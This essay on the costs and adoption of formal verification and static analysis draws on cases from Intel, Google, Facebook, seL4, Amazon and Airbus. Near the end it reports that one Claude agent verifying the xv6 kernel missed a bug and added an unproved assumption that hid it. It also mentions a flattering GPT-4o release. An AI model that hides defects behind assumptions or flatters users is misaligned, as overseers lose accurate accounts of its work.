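Most chip companies have no team like Intel's. The best figures on these companies come from surveys by Wilson Research Group for Siemens, which sells verification software, and from a similar survey in 2007. The surveys cover property checking, in which engineers write a statement about a design and a tool tries to prove it, and automatic formal tools, which have the statements built in.

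| Year | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Formal verification | 19% |
| 2010 | Formal verification | 29% |
| 2012 | Property checking or automatic tools | 32% |
| 2022 | Property checking | 35% |
| 2022 | Automatic tools | 32% |

The first two figures may be too high. *Part 11* of Siemens' 2012 results explains that some participants may have counted equivalence checking, a more common technique that compares two versions of a design, so Siemens changed the question. The 2022 figures, reported in SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, exclude chips that customers can reprogram.

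Automatic tools let companies use proofs without hiring specialists. One such tool looks for deadlocks, in which two parts of a chip wait for each other forever. It derives the statements to be proved from the design, so an engineer doesn't have to write a specification. Use of automatic tools rose by 62 per cent between 2012 and 2014, according to Siemens, and then levelled off for two years. SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* attributes about half of all reported formal use to these tools. That article draws on the head of a company that sells expert verification, who has a reason to stress the limits of automatic tools. They do have limits, though, since a deadlock checker can't show whether a divider gives the right answer.

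Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) again described the use of formal verification as growing. But Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against comparing results directly with earlier editions, because the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 per cent of participants working on non-reprogrammable chips said their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. Wider use of proofs has not been enough to make whole chips reliable. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points to failures that arise when hardware and software interact, even though each part has passed its own checks.

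### Whether one disaster was enough

People at Intel have often told this history as a response to the division bug. At an industry meeting in 2012, Bentley recalled management's reaction as "Don't ever let this happen again" (quoted in McLellan 2019, *JasperGold*). Intel's research group for formal verification did start in early 1995, months after the recall.

But work on formal methods had begun before the bug. Intel helped fund university research on them between 1990 and 1994, according to *Chips with Confidence*, a presentation on the company's verification work. The British chip maker Inmos had applied them to a floating-point unit in the 1980s. Intel could therefore hire people who already knew the techniques. If the flaw had appeared ten years earlier, the $475 million loss might have led to more testing and little else.

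In 1997 the Los Angeles Times reported another floating-point flaw in Intel's chips, this time in the Pentium Pro and Pentium II, after Intel had begun verifying parts of the Pentium Pro. The lesson also spread unevenly within Intel. *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream* (KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues, 2022) describes a drive to increase the use of formal verification at a time when Intel's graphics engineers were still asking why so few teams used it. Those engineers worked for the company that had paid for the recall, so the memory of it can't explain why arithmetic circuits got so much more attention than others.

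A better explanation is that an arithmetic error is unusually hard to repair after sale. Software makers could work around the division flaw with a loss of less than 5 per cent in speed, but only for customers who installed new versions of their programs. From 1995 Intel's processors could load small corrections to their internal instructions at start-up, and in 1997 an operating-system update could handle a different Pentium bug that froze the machine. Yet in 2022 Kaivola and Bar Kama still described errors in basic calculation circuits as impossible to patch. AI labs can usually deal with a faulty product more easily. OpenAI, for example, was able to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. A developer that publishes a model's weights is closer to Intel's position, because it can't recall the copies.

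Intel's potential loss was large because it had sold so many chips. Gwennap estimated that it had shipped four to five million faulty Pentiums and that each would cost about $250 to replace. The cost of a proof, however, doesn't depend on how many chips a company sells. If a person-year cost $250,000, the Core i7 project cost $5 million. It would then have paid for itself by reducing the chance of a $475 million loss by about one percentage point, even without counting the testing it replaced.

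Intel also knew what a correct answer was, and that definition changed little from one processor to the next. New chips had to run old programs, so division had to mean the same thing even when engineers redesigned the divider. The Pentium 4's circuits were almost entirely new, but Intel reused many of its proofs in later projects. Kaivola and colleagues said this code and experience made the Core i7 work possible, and they found later projects considerably easier. But reuse also caused one of the bugs they missed, because a specification copied from an earlier chip no longer matched the new design.

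Neither advantage applies as strongly to interpretability tools. No standard defines how much a model should agree with a user. Intel's engineers preferred, where they could, to prove statements about a circuit's inputs and outputs, because such proofs are less likely to break when the internal design changes. A feature dictionary describes a model's internal computation, so the share of it that carries over depends on how much of that computation survives in the next model.

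## Static analysis at Coverity, Google and Facebook

A programmer can use static analysis without writing a specification or a proof, so it takes far less work than the methods Intel adopted. By 2010 a good analyser could find serious bugs in almost any large program, but many programmers ignored the warnings. Google and Facebook eventually got programmers to take the warnings seriously, mostly by changing when they appeared and who received them.

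### Why developers avoided the tools

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Sixteen were professionals at a large company, and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. The researchers asked about past experience, watched most of the participants use an analyser, and invited them to sketch or describe the tool they would like. They then sorted the remarks by topic and counted how many people made negative remarks about each.

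| Topic | Participants with complaints |
|---|---|
| Understanding the warnings | 19 |
| Adjusting the tool to their needs | 17 |
| Fitting the tool into their work | 15 |
| The tool's output, including false positives | 14 |
| Using the tool in a team | 9 |

All 20 thought static analysis was worthwhile. Their most common complaint was that they couldn't tell from a warning what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do about it. Some said they would mind false positives less if the tool presented its results better.

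The counts don't show which complaint made anyone give up a tool. Everyone in the sample had used static analysis, so the interviews can't show why some companies never tried it.

### What Coverity learned from its customers

Coverity began as an academic research project, and its founders started selling the analyser in 2002. About 700 customers had licensed it by the end of 2009. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes the difficulties of turning the research into a commercial product.

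Each new customer was expensive to win. Coverity usually sent a salesperson and an engineer to run the analyser on the customer's own code, often in the morning, and present the results that afternoon. The analyser also had to read the many variants of C that customers' compilers accepted. Some of Coverity's best engineers worked only on this, and the company bought obsolete compilers on eBay to find out what they accepted.

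False positives easily caused trouble once they exceeded 30 per cent of warnings, and Coverity aimed for less than 20 per cent in its established checks. The time wasted doesn't fully explain this limit. If a share f of warnings is false and each warning takes t minutes to investigate, the average time spent per real bug is

t / (1 − f)

If each warning takes 15 minutes to check, finding one real bug takes about 17 minutes when 10 per cent of warnings are false and 21 minutes when 30 per cent are, and few people would abandon a useful tool over the extra four minutes.

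Bessey and colleagues attribute the trouble to lost trust. Programmers who expect false warnings stop working through the complicated ones and label them false too, which makes the tool look even worse. If the first three or so warnings are wrong, people tend to dismiss the whole tool.

Programmers also rejected correct warnings. When the analyser found code that wrote past the end of an array, one programmer insisted that the language standard allowed it. Coverity abandoned some analyses because their warnings were too hard to understand. For many years it didn't report concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. It could find these errors fairly easily but couldn't explain them to enough users.

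Some customers objected even to improvements in the analyser. It reported about 2,400 errors in one company's code, and the programmers fixed roughly half of them. Then the company installed a newer version, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade had apparently undone the team's work, and wanted to know why Coverity had missed the extra errors the first time. Some customers stopped upgrading. Coverity tried to keep the change in reported errors below 5 per cent per release, which ruled out many better methods of analysis. An AI lab that retrains its feature dictionary could meet similar resistance if engineers have to relearn what the features mean.

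Some customers didn't care about the bugs. When shown an error that would crash their program, they replied that somebody would call if it happened. Companies with more than about 1,000 warnings commonly left the old ones alone and fixed only new ones. Bessey and colleagues saw some sense in this, because repairing old code that works can break it.

### Three failures with FindBugs

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) recounts three early attempts to get Google's engineers to use FindBugs, an analyser for Java programs developed by two American academics.

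In 2006 Google began running FindBugs every night on its entire codebase and listing the results on a dashboard. The analyser found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the page. The team responsible then sorted new warnings by hand and filed reports on the most important. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog:

| Stage | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Reported by FindBugs | 9,473 |
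| Reviewed by engineers | 3,954 |
| Led to a bug report | 1,746 |
| Fixed | 640 |

The engineers fixed 16 per cent of the warnings they reviewed, or 7 per cent of the total. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to repair. The engineers had filed reports on nearly three times as many warnings as they fixed, so doubt about the warnings wasn't the main obstacle.

For its third attempt, the team moved the warnings into code review, where another engineer reads a proposed change before it joins the shared codebase. Results were sometimes late or out of date, the tool reported old problems as new, and engineers lost confidence in it. Engineers could also set their own filters, so two people looking at the same change might see different warnings. Google dropped the arrangement in 2011. In 2014, only 35 developers ran FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them just once.

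### Tricorder and the "Not useful" button

Google next added its most reliable checks to the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. If one of these checks finds a mistake, the code won't compile, so the engineer can't ignore it. Before switching on a new check, the central team prepared fixes for every existing mistake it would catch in the codebase and sent them to the responsible engineers for approval. In a survey of engineers who received such fixes, 2 per cent responded negatively.

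Many useful checks weren't certain enough to block a program. Google built Tricorder for these checks (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, *Tricorder*, 2015). When an engineer proposes a change, Tricorder runs a set of analysers and posts their warnings as comments in the code review, normally within ten minutes. By default, most analysers comment only on the lines the engineer changed. Many warnings include a fix that the engineer can apply by clicking a button.

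The team defined an effective false positive as any warning on which the developer chooses not to act. A correct warning that nobody understands counts as one, whereas an incorrect warning that prompts someone to make the code clearer does not. To estimate how often this happened, Tricorder offered a "Not useful" button and calculated

not-useful rate = NU / (NU + PF + AF)

where NU is the number of clicks on "Not useful", PF the number on "Please fix", with which a reviewer asks for a repair, and AF the number on "Apply fix". In 2015 a rate of 10 per cent put an analyser on probation, and above 25 per cent the team could turn it off immediately. According to the 2018 paper, the team disabled any analyser above 10 per cent until its authors improved it. The lead author had chosen the 10 per cent limit somewhat arbitrarily, but it seemed to satisfy developers.

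By January 2018 Tricorder was analysing about 50,000 changes a day. Each day reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, authors applied about 3,000 automatic repairs, and people clicked "Not useful" 250 times. "Not useful" clicks were therefore about 3 per cent of these responses. That figure probably makes the warnings look better than they were, because it leaves out developers who silently ignored a warning, which the team's definition counts as an effective false positive. But it also leaves out the many developers who fixed problems before a reviewer could ask them to, which makes the warnings look worse.

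The button also helped with the misunderstandings that had troubled Coverity. One check warned programmers when they passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week somebody complained that the warning was wrong, but it was always right, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The team added that fact to the message and the complaints stopped. Coverity could rarely see its customers' code, so problems there were much harder to diagnose.

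Google removed personal settings and let only whole projects customise their checks, the opposite of what most of Johnson and colleagues' participants wanted. In its experience, developers who had cleaned up their code lost interest when teammates with different settings kept adding the same faults.

### How Infer checks a change in minutes

Google's widely used analysers were fairly simple and didn't follow a problem from one procedure (a named block of code that other code can call) into another. In 2018 Google considered the upfront investment in analysis across procedures prohibitive. Even working out whether the investment would pay off would have been expensive, and the company still had plenty of simple checks to add. So a very large firm can decline to pay a fixed cost it can afford while cheaper tools continue to produce results.

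Facebook did pay for deeper analysis. It could fix its website several times a day, but a fix to a mobile app reached only the people who installed the update. Like Intel, Facebook therefore had more reason to find bugs before release.

Facebook also had earlier work to build on. Academics had developed the underlying methods between 2005 and 2011, according to a case study submitted to REF, the UK's assessment of university research. Two of them founded a company, Monoidics, to sell the resulting analyser, Infer, and Facebook bought the company in 2013.

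*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) explains that Infer examines each procedure separately and stores a short summary of what the procedure needs and what it can return. The shop's `average_rating` function crashed when `count` was zero, so a summary in this style would record that `count` must not be zero. If another procedure displays a new product and passes a count of zero to `average_rating`, the analyser can compare that value with the summary and print a warning without examining the function again.

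This avoids repeated work. Suppose 21 procedures form a chain in which each one calls the next twice. An analyser that followed every call separately would examine the last procedure 2^20 times, or about a million. With summaries, it can examine each procedure once. When an engineer changes one procedure, Infer can also reuse its summaries of others instead of processing the whole codebase. Checking a change typically takes 15 to 20 minutes, including the time to fetch and build the code, while analysing a whole app can take more than an hour.

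A summary has to leave things out to stay short. An analysis that looks for crashes might record only whether a procedure can return an empty value. Omitting too much makes the analyser print false warnings, while including too much slows it down.

In 2017 Facebook looked at the bugs its engineers had fixed. In some categories, including security problems and crashes caused by null values, more than half of the fixed bugs involved several procedures, so checks limited to one procedure would have missed them.

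### From near zero to 70 per cent

Facebook first ran Infer overnight on its Android code. The team picked out 20 to 30 problems and assigned each to the developer who seemed best able to solve it. Almost nobody did anything, even though the team believed that fewer than 20 per cent of the warnings were false.

The team then ran Infer during code review, and developers fixed more than 70 per cent of the problems it reported. The analysis and its false positive rate were the same as before. Developers explained that an overnight report forced them to drop their current task and recall other code, which might not be theirs. A warning during review concerned code they were already discussing.

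The overnight trial was small, and the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, because the overnight lists covered different bugs, in code that had already survived testing and use. Google found a similar difference when it surveyed its developers, who judged 74 per cent of the problems that stopped their programs from compiling to be real, but only 21 per cent of those in code already in the codebase. Some of the increase at Facebook may therefore have come from reporting bugs that were more worth fixing. Google's failure with FindBugs in code review also shows that good timing isn't enough if people don't trust the results.

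Once developers trusted Infer, some asked for more. In 2016 its team was working on a tool to prove that Android code was free of data races, a type of concurrency error. Engineers about to convert part of Facebook's app to run several tasks at once needed help sooner than the team had planned, so the team gave up on full proofs and built a faster tool that reported likely races. In the year to March 2018, developers made more than 2,500 fixes in response to its warnings. They fixed only about half of what it reported, but said they valued the warnings because such errors are hard to track down by hand.

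Long lists of warnings did work for Facebook's security engineers. They used another analyser, Zoncolan, which checked more than 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes. They were willing to sort through many false positives because finding vulnerabilities was their job and missing one could do serious damage. Zoncolan found 43 per cent of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or rewards for outside researchers.

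### The cost to each user

At all three companies, a central team bore most of the fixed cost. Coverity spread its costs over hundreds of customers, while Google and Facebook spread theirs over thousands of engineers. Adoption depended much less on the fixed cost than on the time and attention each user then had to give the tool.

A rough calculation for Tricorder shows how large that second cost can be. Two or three people maintained the platform in 2015. At $250,000 a year each, the figure used earlier for Intel's engineers, three would cost $750,000. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" on an average of 716 warnings a day, or about 260,000 a year, so maintenance cost less than $3 for each one. An engineer at the same rate costs about $2 a minute, so saving one minute on each of those warnings would be worth about as much as the pay of two maintainers. This leaves out computing and the work of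 other teams, which contributed most of the checks.

In the break-even formula, c_i, the cost of each fix with the interpretability tools, should include users' time. A lab that counts only computing will underestimate it. Users spend time checking a probe's false alarms and puzzling over badly described features, such as the mislabelled one for gushing compliments that Bohacek and colleagues found. A specialist safety team might persist, as Facebook's security engineers did, but engineers with a product to release are less likely to.

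### AI models as readers of warnings

AI is reducing the cost of reading warnings. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that using language models to sort real warnings from false ones cost 0.11 to 12 cents and took 2 to 110 seconds per warning, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for a person. The study concludes that the models can replace at least one round of manual review.

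The savings are largest for analysers with many false positives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) uses 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 40 were real bugs. At 15 minutes per warning, an engineer would spend 75 minutes per real bug, which costs about $156 at the rate above. At 12 cents per warning, a model would cost 60 cents per real bug.

But a model can discard real bugs too. Suppose one removed 90 per cent of the false warnings in this set and kept 90 per cent of the real ones. An engineer would have 52 warnings to read instead of 200, but the warnings for four real bugs would be lost. Of the remaining warnings, 31 per cent would still be false, which is about the level at which Coverity's customers began to lose trust.

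*The Hitchhiker's Guide* tries to reduce the risk by not letting the model make the final decision. In its system, EVIDENT, the model writes a harness, which is extra code that gives the static analyser the context it lacks for a particular warning. The analyser then checks the warning again, and any it can't resolve stay on the list for a person to inspect.

Automation can also help with repairs. Before today's coding tools, Facebook's *Getafix* learned from engineers' past corrections and suggested fixes for Infer's warnings, and engineers then approved the fixes. A coding agent could deal with warnings about its own code before a person reviews the change, so no engineer would have to switch tasks.

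Cheap filtering also cuts the work needed to reduce false positives, which was one of Google's reasons for not building deeper analysis. Google would still have to pay for the infrastructure to analyse more than two billion lines of code.

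## Proved software: the seL4 kernel and Amazon's cloud

Software companies have less reason than chip makers to pay for proofs, because they can usually send customers a fix. Researchers in Sydney nevertheless proved the seL4 operating-system kernel correct, but few companies did the same. Amazon has used similar methods on parts of its cloud and keeps extending their use, partly because they help its engineers make code run faster.

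### What the team proved about seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only the minimum and leaves jobs such as storing files to ordinary programs. If a kernel has a flaw, an attacker who takes over one program may be able to take over all of them.

The team wrote an abstract specification, a mathematical description of how the kernel should respond to every request. Using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof, they then showed that

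behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

The symbol means that everything on the left is also on the right. The specification doesn't allow the kernel to crash, so the C code can't crash either, as long as the hardware works as the proof assumes.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes further proofs built on this one. With suitable settings, no program can change or read another's data without permission. Another proof covers the compiled code for one type of processor, so users needn't trust the compiler. None of the proofs rules out leaks through timing, where a program learns a secret from how long something takes.

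The original proof, completed in 2009, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of C. By the team's account, about nine of those person-years went into general tools and libraries, and proving a similar kernel would take only about six, or 70 per cent less effort. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the original effort at about 22 person-years, and *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 31.2. The counts probably differ because they include different parts of the work.

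The team compared its effort with that of Pistachio, a similar kernel without proofs. It also estimated what conventional certification would take at the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. At $250,000 per person-year, the figure used earlier for Intel's engineers, the costs are:

| Kernel of about 8,700 lines | Person-years | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|
| Pistachio, without proofs | 6 | about $170 |
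| seL4, with proofs | 20 | about $575 |
| Conventional certification at the highest level | 45.9 | about $1,320 |

Even at 31.2 person-years, seL4 would cost only about $900 a line. The proofs were therefore expensive for ordinary software but cheap for software that must meet the strictest security requirements. However, the certification figure is an estimate by the people who did the proofs.

### From a helicopter to wider use

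In 2013 professional attackers working for DARPA, the US military's research agency, hacked Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer on seL4. They first ran the old software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, then split it into isolated parts. They rewrote the most sensitive parts but left the camera software on ordinary Linux, expecting it to have flaws.

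In February 2017, rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the helicopter in flight. They compromised some subsystems but didn't affect safe operation. About 10,000 lines of proved code had protected a much larger unproved system, although the argument that the whole helicopter was secure remained informal.

*Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)* (Andronick, 2019) lists uses of seL4 in cars, aircraft, space, military equipment and industry. DARPA grants paid for some of these projects. The seL4 team also publishes the code and proofs, so a new user avoids most of the fixed cost.

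### Why most of the industry did not follow

A company that adopts seL4 still has to redesign its system around the kernel. If it wants proofs of its own code, it needs specialists and a lot of time. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) attributes the limited use of formal verification to these demands. One of its examples is CompCert, a proved compiler for C, which took six person-years and needed a proof eight times as long as the program.

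Proofs also make software harder to change. By 2019 the seL4 team was maintaining more than a million lines of proof. The team can't adopt a code change that breaks a proof until somebody repairs the proof. Most software companies release updates too often to work this way unless repairs are quick.

The threat of lawsuits did little to persuade companies to prove their software correct. The computer scientist Tony Hoare, who described a method for such proofs in 1969, had expected companies to adopt them for fear of being sued over software errors. Forty years later, he concluded that a company could always defend itself by showing it had followed state-of-the-art practice. Since hardly anyone proved software, testing was enough for that defense. Hoare thought lower costs would be a far more effective incentive.

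### Nine person-months for two algorithms

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), hired the verification company Galois to prove only parts of the software that encrypts customers' data correct. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (Dodds, 2022) reports that the proofs for two algorithms in AWS's cryptographic library took about nine person-months. The algorithms were AES-256-GCM, which encrypts data, and SHA-384, which computes a short fingerprint that reveals whether data has changed. At the rate used above, the work cost just under $190,000.

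The code was hard to verify because Amazon's engineers had optimised it heavily and Galois couldn't substantially change it. But it was self-contained, and the algorithms already had exact definitions. A few difficult steps took most of the effort. Galois also became more productive with practice. After five years with mostly the same staff, it completed a proof about ten times as complex as its early ones.

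Galois reruns its proofs whenever an engineer changes the code, a practice it took from the Infer team at Facebook. The check usually has to finish within an hour, and often within 20 minutes, so engineers split long proofs into parts that run in parallel. Many small code changes don't require anyone to repair the proof, but some do, and a failed proof holds up the release. Dodds warns that a team will probably switch off a proof that holds up releases without good reason. In one deployment, the proofs had run for more than four years, over hundreds of code changes.

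### A billion decisions a second

Amazon made a much larger investment in its authorization engine, the software that decides whether a user may read a file or start a server. More than 200 AWS services call it, over a billion times a second in total. A mistake could lock customers out or expose their data, and by 2019 engineers found it hard to convince themselves that complex changes were safe.

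Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* how they replaced the engine over four years. They wrote the new one in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and translated it into Java, the language of the old engine. The engine's central rule is to allow a request if at least one of the customer's policies allows it and none forbids it, and otherwise to refuse it. The specification states this rule plainly, without regard to speed, and the proof shows that the optimised program always gives the same answer.

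The finished program had 2,751 lines of Dafny, with 11,570 lines of specification and proof. Adding the descriptions of Java's libraries brings the supporting work to about five lines for each line of program, compared with 20 for the first version of seL4.

The proof couldn't show that the specification matched the old engine, whose behaviour customers depended on. The team therefore ran both engines on real requests throughout 2023, starting with 0.1 per cent of requests and increasing to all of them. This exposed unusual cases that the specification had missed, and the team deployed eight versions before it was satisfied. The last version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests, equivalent to about 12 days of traffic. Amazon switched to the new engine in 2024 without incident.

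Chakarov and colleagues don't give the cost. Suppose 20 people worked on the project for four years at $250,000 each, for a total of $20 million. The engine handles about 3.15 × 10^16 calls a year, so even if Amazon charged the whole project to a single year, the cost would be

$20,000,000 / (3.15 × 10^16) ≈ $0.00000000063 per call

or about 63 cents per billion calls. A company with 1,000 calls a second would pay 63 cents per thousand calls for the same work.

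### Proofs that made code faster

The new engine is three times as fast as the old one, and that speed may be worth more to Amazon than the errors the new engine prevents. If the old engine used 30 microseconds of processor time per call, the new one saves 20. At a billion calls a second, that frees 20,000 processor cores. If a core costs two cents an hour, Amazon saves $3.5 million a year and recovers the assumed $20 million in just under six years.

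*Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* reports similar gains elsewhere at Amazon. Engineers made RSA encryption up to 94 per cent faster on one of the company's processors and proved that the optimised code was correct. A formal model also helped them cut the network round trips needed to complete some transactions in the Aurora database from two to one and a half. Amazon uses the same specifications to check designs, test code and monitor running systems, which spreads the cost of writing them.

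These are Amazon's own figures, and a careful rewrite without proofs might have brought some of the same speed. But the proofs made cautious engineers more willing to adopt optimisations.

### Other proved systems

Huang and colleagues looked beyond these well-known projects by searching the literature and circulating a questionnaire. They found 65 candidates and describe 32 systems in their extended survey. Effort ranged from a quarter of a person-year for CoCon, which manages submissions to academic conferences, to 250 person-years for software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The median was about two person-years among the 24 systems with a figure, so seL4 is a misleading guide to how much effort a typical project takes.

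The median is probably too low as a forecast for a company starting now. The survey has survivorship bias because it includes only systems that were both proved and in use, which leaves out projects that ran out of money or never reached users. For commercial systems, Huang and colleagues often had to rely on developers' accounts. The proofs also differ in what they cover, and some show only that a program is free of certain errors. The survey includes Microsoft's Hyper-V, although other researchers describe its proofs as incomplete.

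Effort figures also tend to leave out maintenance. The survey criticises earlier studies for paying too little attention to maintenance and to what happens after deployment. A proof that takes two person-years to write can require more than that over its lifetime if every new version of the program breaks it.

### The price of a proof in 2025 and 2026

Language models have sharply reduced the cost of writing and repairing proofs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested several models on proof tasks from systems software. GPT-5 solved 56 per cent of the tasks at an average of 52 cents per task. Opus 4.5 was more successful but cost $52 per task in one setting, and one of its failed attempts cost more than $500.

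*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimated what the seL4 proof would cost at such prices. It divided the proof into 70,000 to 140,000 goals and assumed $12.60 for each, for a total of $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees. The original 20 person-years would cost $5 million at the rate used above.

A few months later, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, two researchers at MIT, beat that estimate on a real kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how they used Claude agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. They proved, among other things, that it keeps programs isolated and that its files survive a power failure. The work took 102 days, produced 1.6 million lines of proof and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6's code.

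They spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus the rent of cloud machines. The flat subscription price probably understates the computing cost. The agents processed 174 billion tokens of input, nearly all of it text stored from earlier requests. At Opus 4.5's price of $5 per million tokens, and assuming that stored text costs a tenth as much, the input would have cost about $98,000. If both researchers worked full time, their labour would add about $140,000. The total is roughly $36 per line, a sixteenth of the figure for seL4.

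The two kernels aren't directly comparable. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores running at once, which the original seL4 proof didn't, but it doesn't rule out one program obtaining another's private data. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could also build on 17 more years of research, but these differences are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

Maintenance became easier too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof for 26 new versions of xv6. Among the 25 updates they could measure, the median took 35 minutes of the agents' time and two instructions from a person. The slowest took about 12 hours.

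In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Anthropic sells Claude, and Anthropic's report isn't entirely independent of the xv6 project because Zeldovich also co-wrote it. But a computer can check the proofs, whoever wrote them.

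A fixed cost can therefore fall by a large factor within a few years. This strengthens the case for waiting, since a company that started a large proof in 2024 might have paid several times as much as one that started in 2026. Years of low adoption are also a poor guide to what companies will do once the price has dropped. The cost of interpretability tools could fall in the same way if AI agents take over much of the work.

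### Someone still has to write the specification

Anthropic avoided much of the difficulty by proving properties that nearly every library should have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for inputs under 64 megabytes. A program can meet these conditions and still give the wrong answer. The proofs start from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed programs large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether they break.

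Another project used the original code as the specification. *lf-lean*, a report by Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on the library proofs, describes translating 1,276 statements from a textbook into another proof language and proving that each translation kept the original meaning. AI models completed 97 per cent of them without help. People spent about two days on six of the hardest, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years for doing everything by hand. This approach requires an earlier version that already does exactly what the owner wants, which most software lacks.

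For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to do much of the design themselves, and their instructions to the agents came to 160,000 words. When the researchers hadn't fully understood a problem, agents sometimes worked for days without getting closer to a proof. One agent failed to notice a bug in the kernel and added an unproved assumption that hid it. Near the end, the researchers discovered that their theorem about power failures assumed a fresh disk after every restart, so it proved nothing about whether files survived. The agents had recorded this assumption in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

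A computer checks the 1.6 million lines of proof, so nobody needs to read them. But to know what the main theorem means, a person has to understand about 4,600 lines of definitions and the model of the processor. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but the xv6 project supports their view.

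Even a good specification covers only part of a working system. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a version of zlib, a widely used compression program, that had been proved correct, and found a bug in the runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. The proof had assumed that the runtime was correct.

Amazon's engine gives a rough idea of how much money cheaper proofs can save. Only a third of the effort went into the specification, the proofs and the program itself. Translating the program into Java took another third, and testing took the rest. On the assumed budget of $20 million, free proofs would therefore have saved less than $6.7 million. AI could also reduce the other costs, but Amazon would still have had to decide which requests the engine should allow.

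## Aircraft and railways: adoption under certification rules

Unlike Intel and Amazon, a company that writes flight-control or train-control software can't decide for itself how much assurance to buy, because an authority has to approve the aircraft or railway before it carries passengers. The supplier has to pay for a lot of checking anyway, so a proof becomes attractive once the authority accepts it in place of more expensive checks.

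### Five levels of aircraft software

Aviation authorities accept a standard called DO-178C as the usual way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. Industry committees released it in December 2011 to replace DO-178B, which dated from 1992. It grades software by the worst effect a failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
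| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, such as injuries or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor, such as inconvenience to passengers | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

*Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) reports that Airbus software that carries out the pilot's commands, issues warnings or handles communication is typically at levels A to C. Maintenance software is usually at level D or E.

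An objective is something the developer must establish, for example that the code meets its detailed requirements. *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (Wiels, Delmas and colleagues, 2012) points out that the standard doesn't prescribe a development process. But DO-178B was written on the assumption that developers would check the finished program by running tests, and it had strict rules on how many they had to run. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "a and b", that takes three tests: both true, only a true, and only b true. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11.

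Brahmi and colleagues put verification at about 70 per cent of Airbus's development costs for this kind of software. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that some projects spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development work. The cost of the existing method in the break-even formula is therefore high, and the supplier can't avoid it by doing less verification.

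### When a proof can replace a test

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative. Airbus used this mention to negotiate with the authorities over software for its A380 airliner. When the committees began revising the standard in 2005, they set up a group on formal methods. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) gives Airbus's experience as one reason, along with growing concern about the limits of testing. The resulting supplement, DO-333, lets a developer use proofs as the main evidence for many objectives.

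A proof doesn't run the program, so it can't show which lines the tests have reached. Moy and Ledinot describe what the developer must show instead:

- The developer has proved every requirement and justified every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- The requirements give an output for every possible input. A specification of the shop's `average_rating` function that covered only products with ratings would fail here.
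- Data flows through the program only as the design intended.
- The program contains no code without a purpose. Part of this check is still a review by a person.

Engineers prove properties of the source code, but the aircraft runs the compiled code, so they must also show that compilation preserved those properties. Airbus first did this by analysing the compiler's output and later adopted CompCert, the formally verified C compiler.

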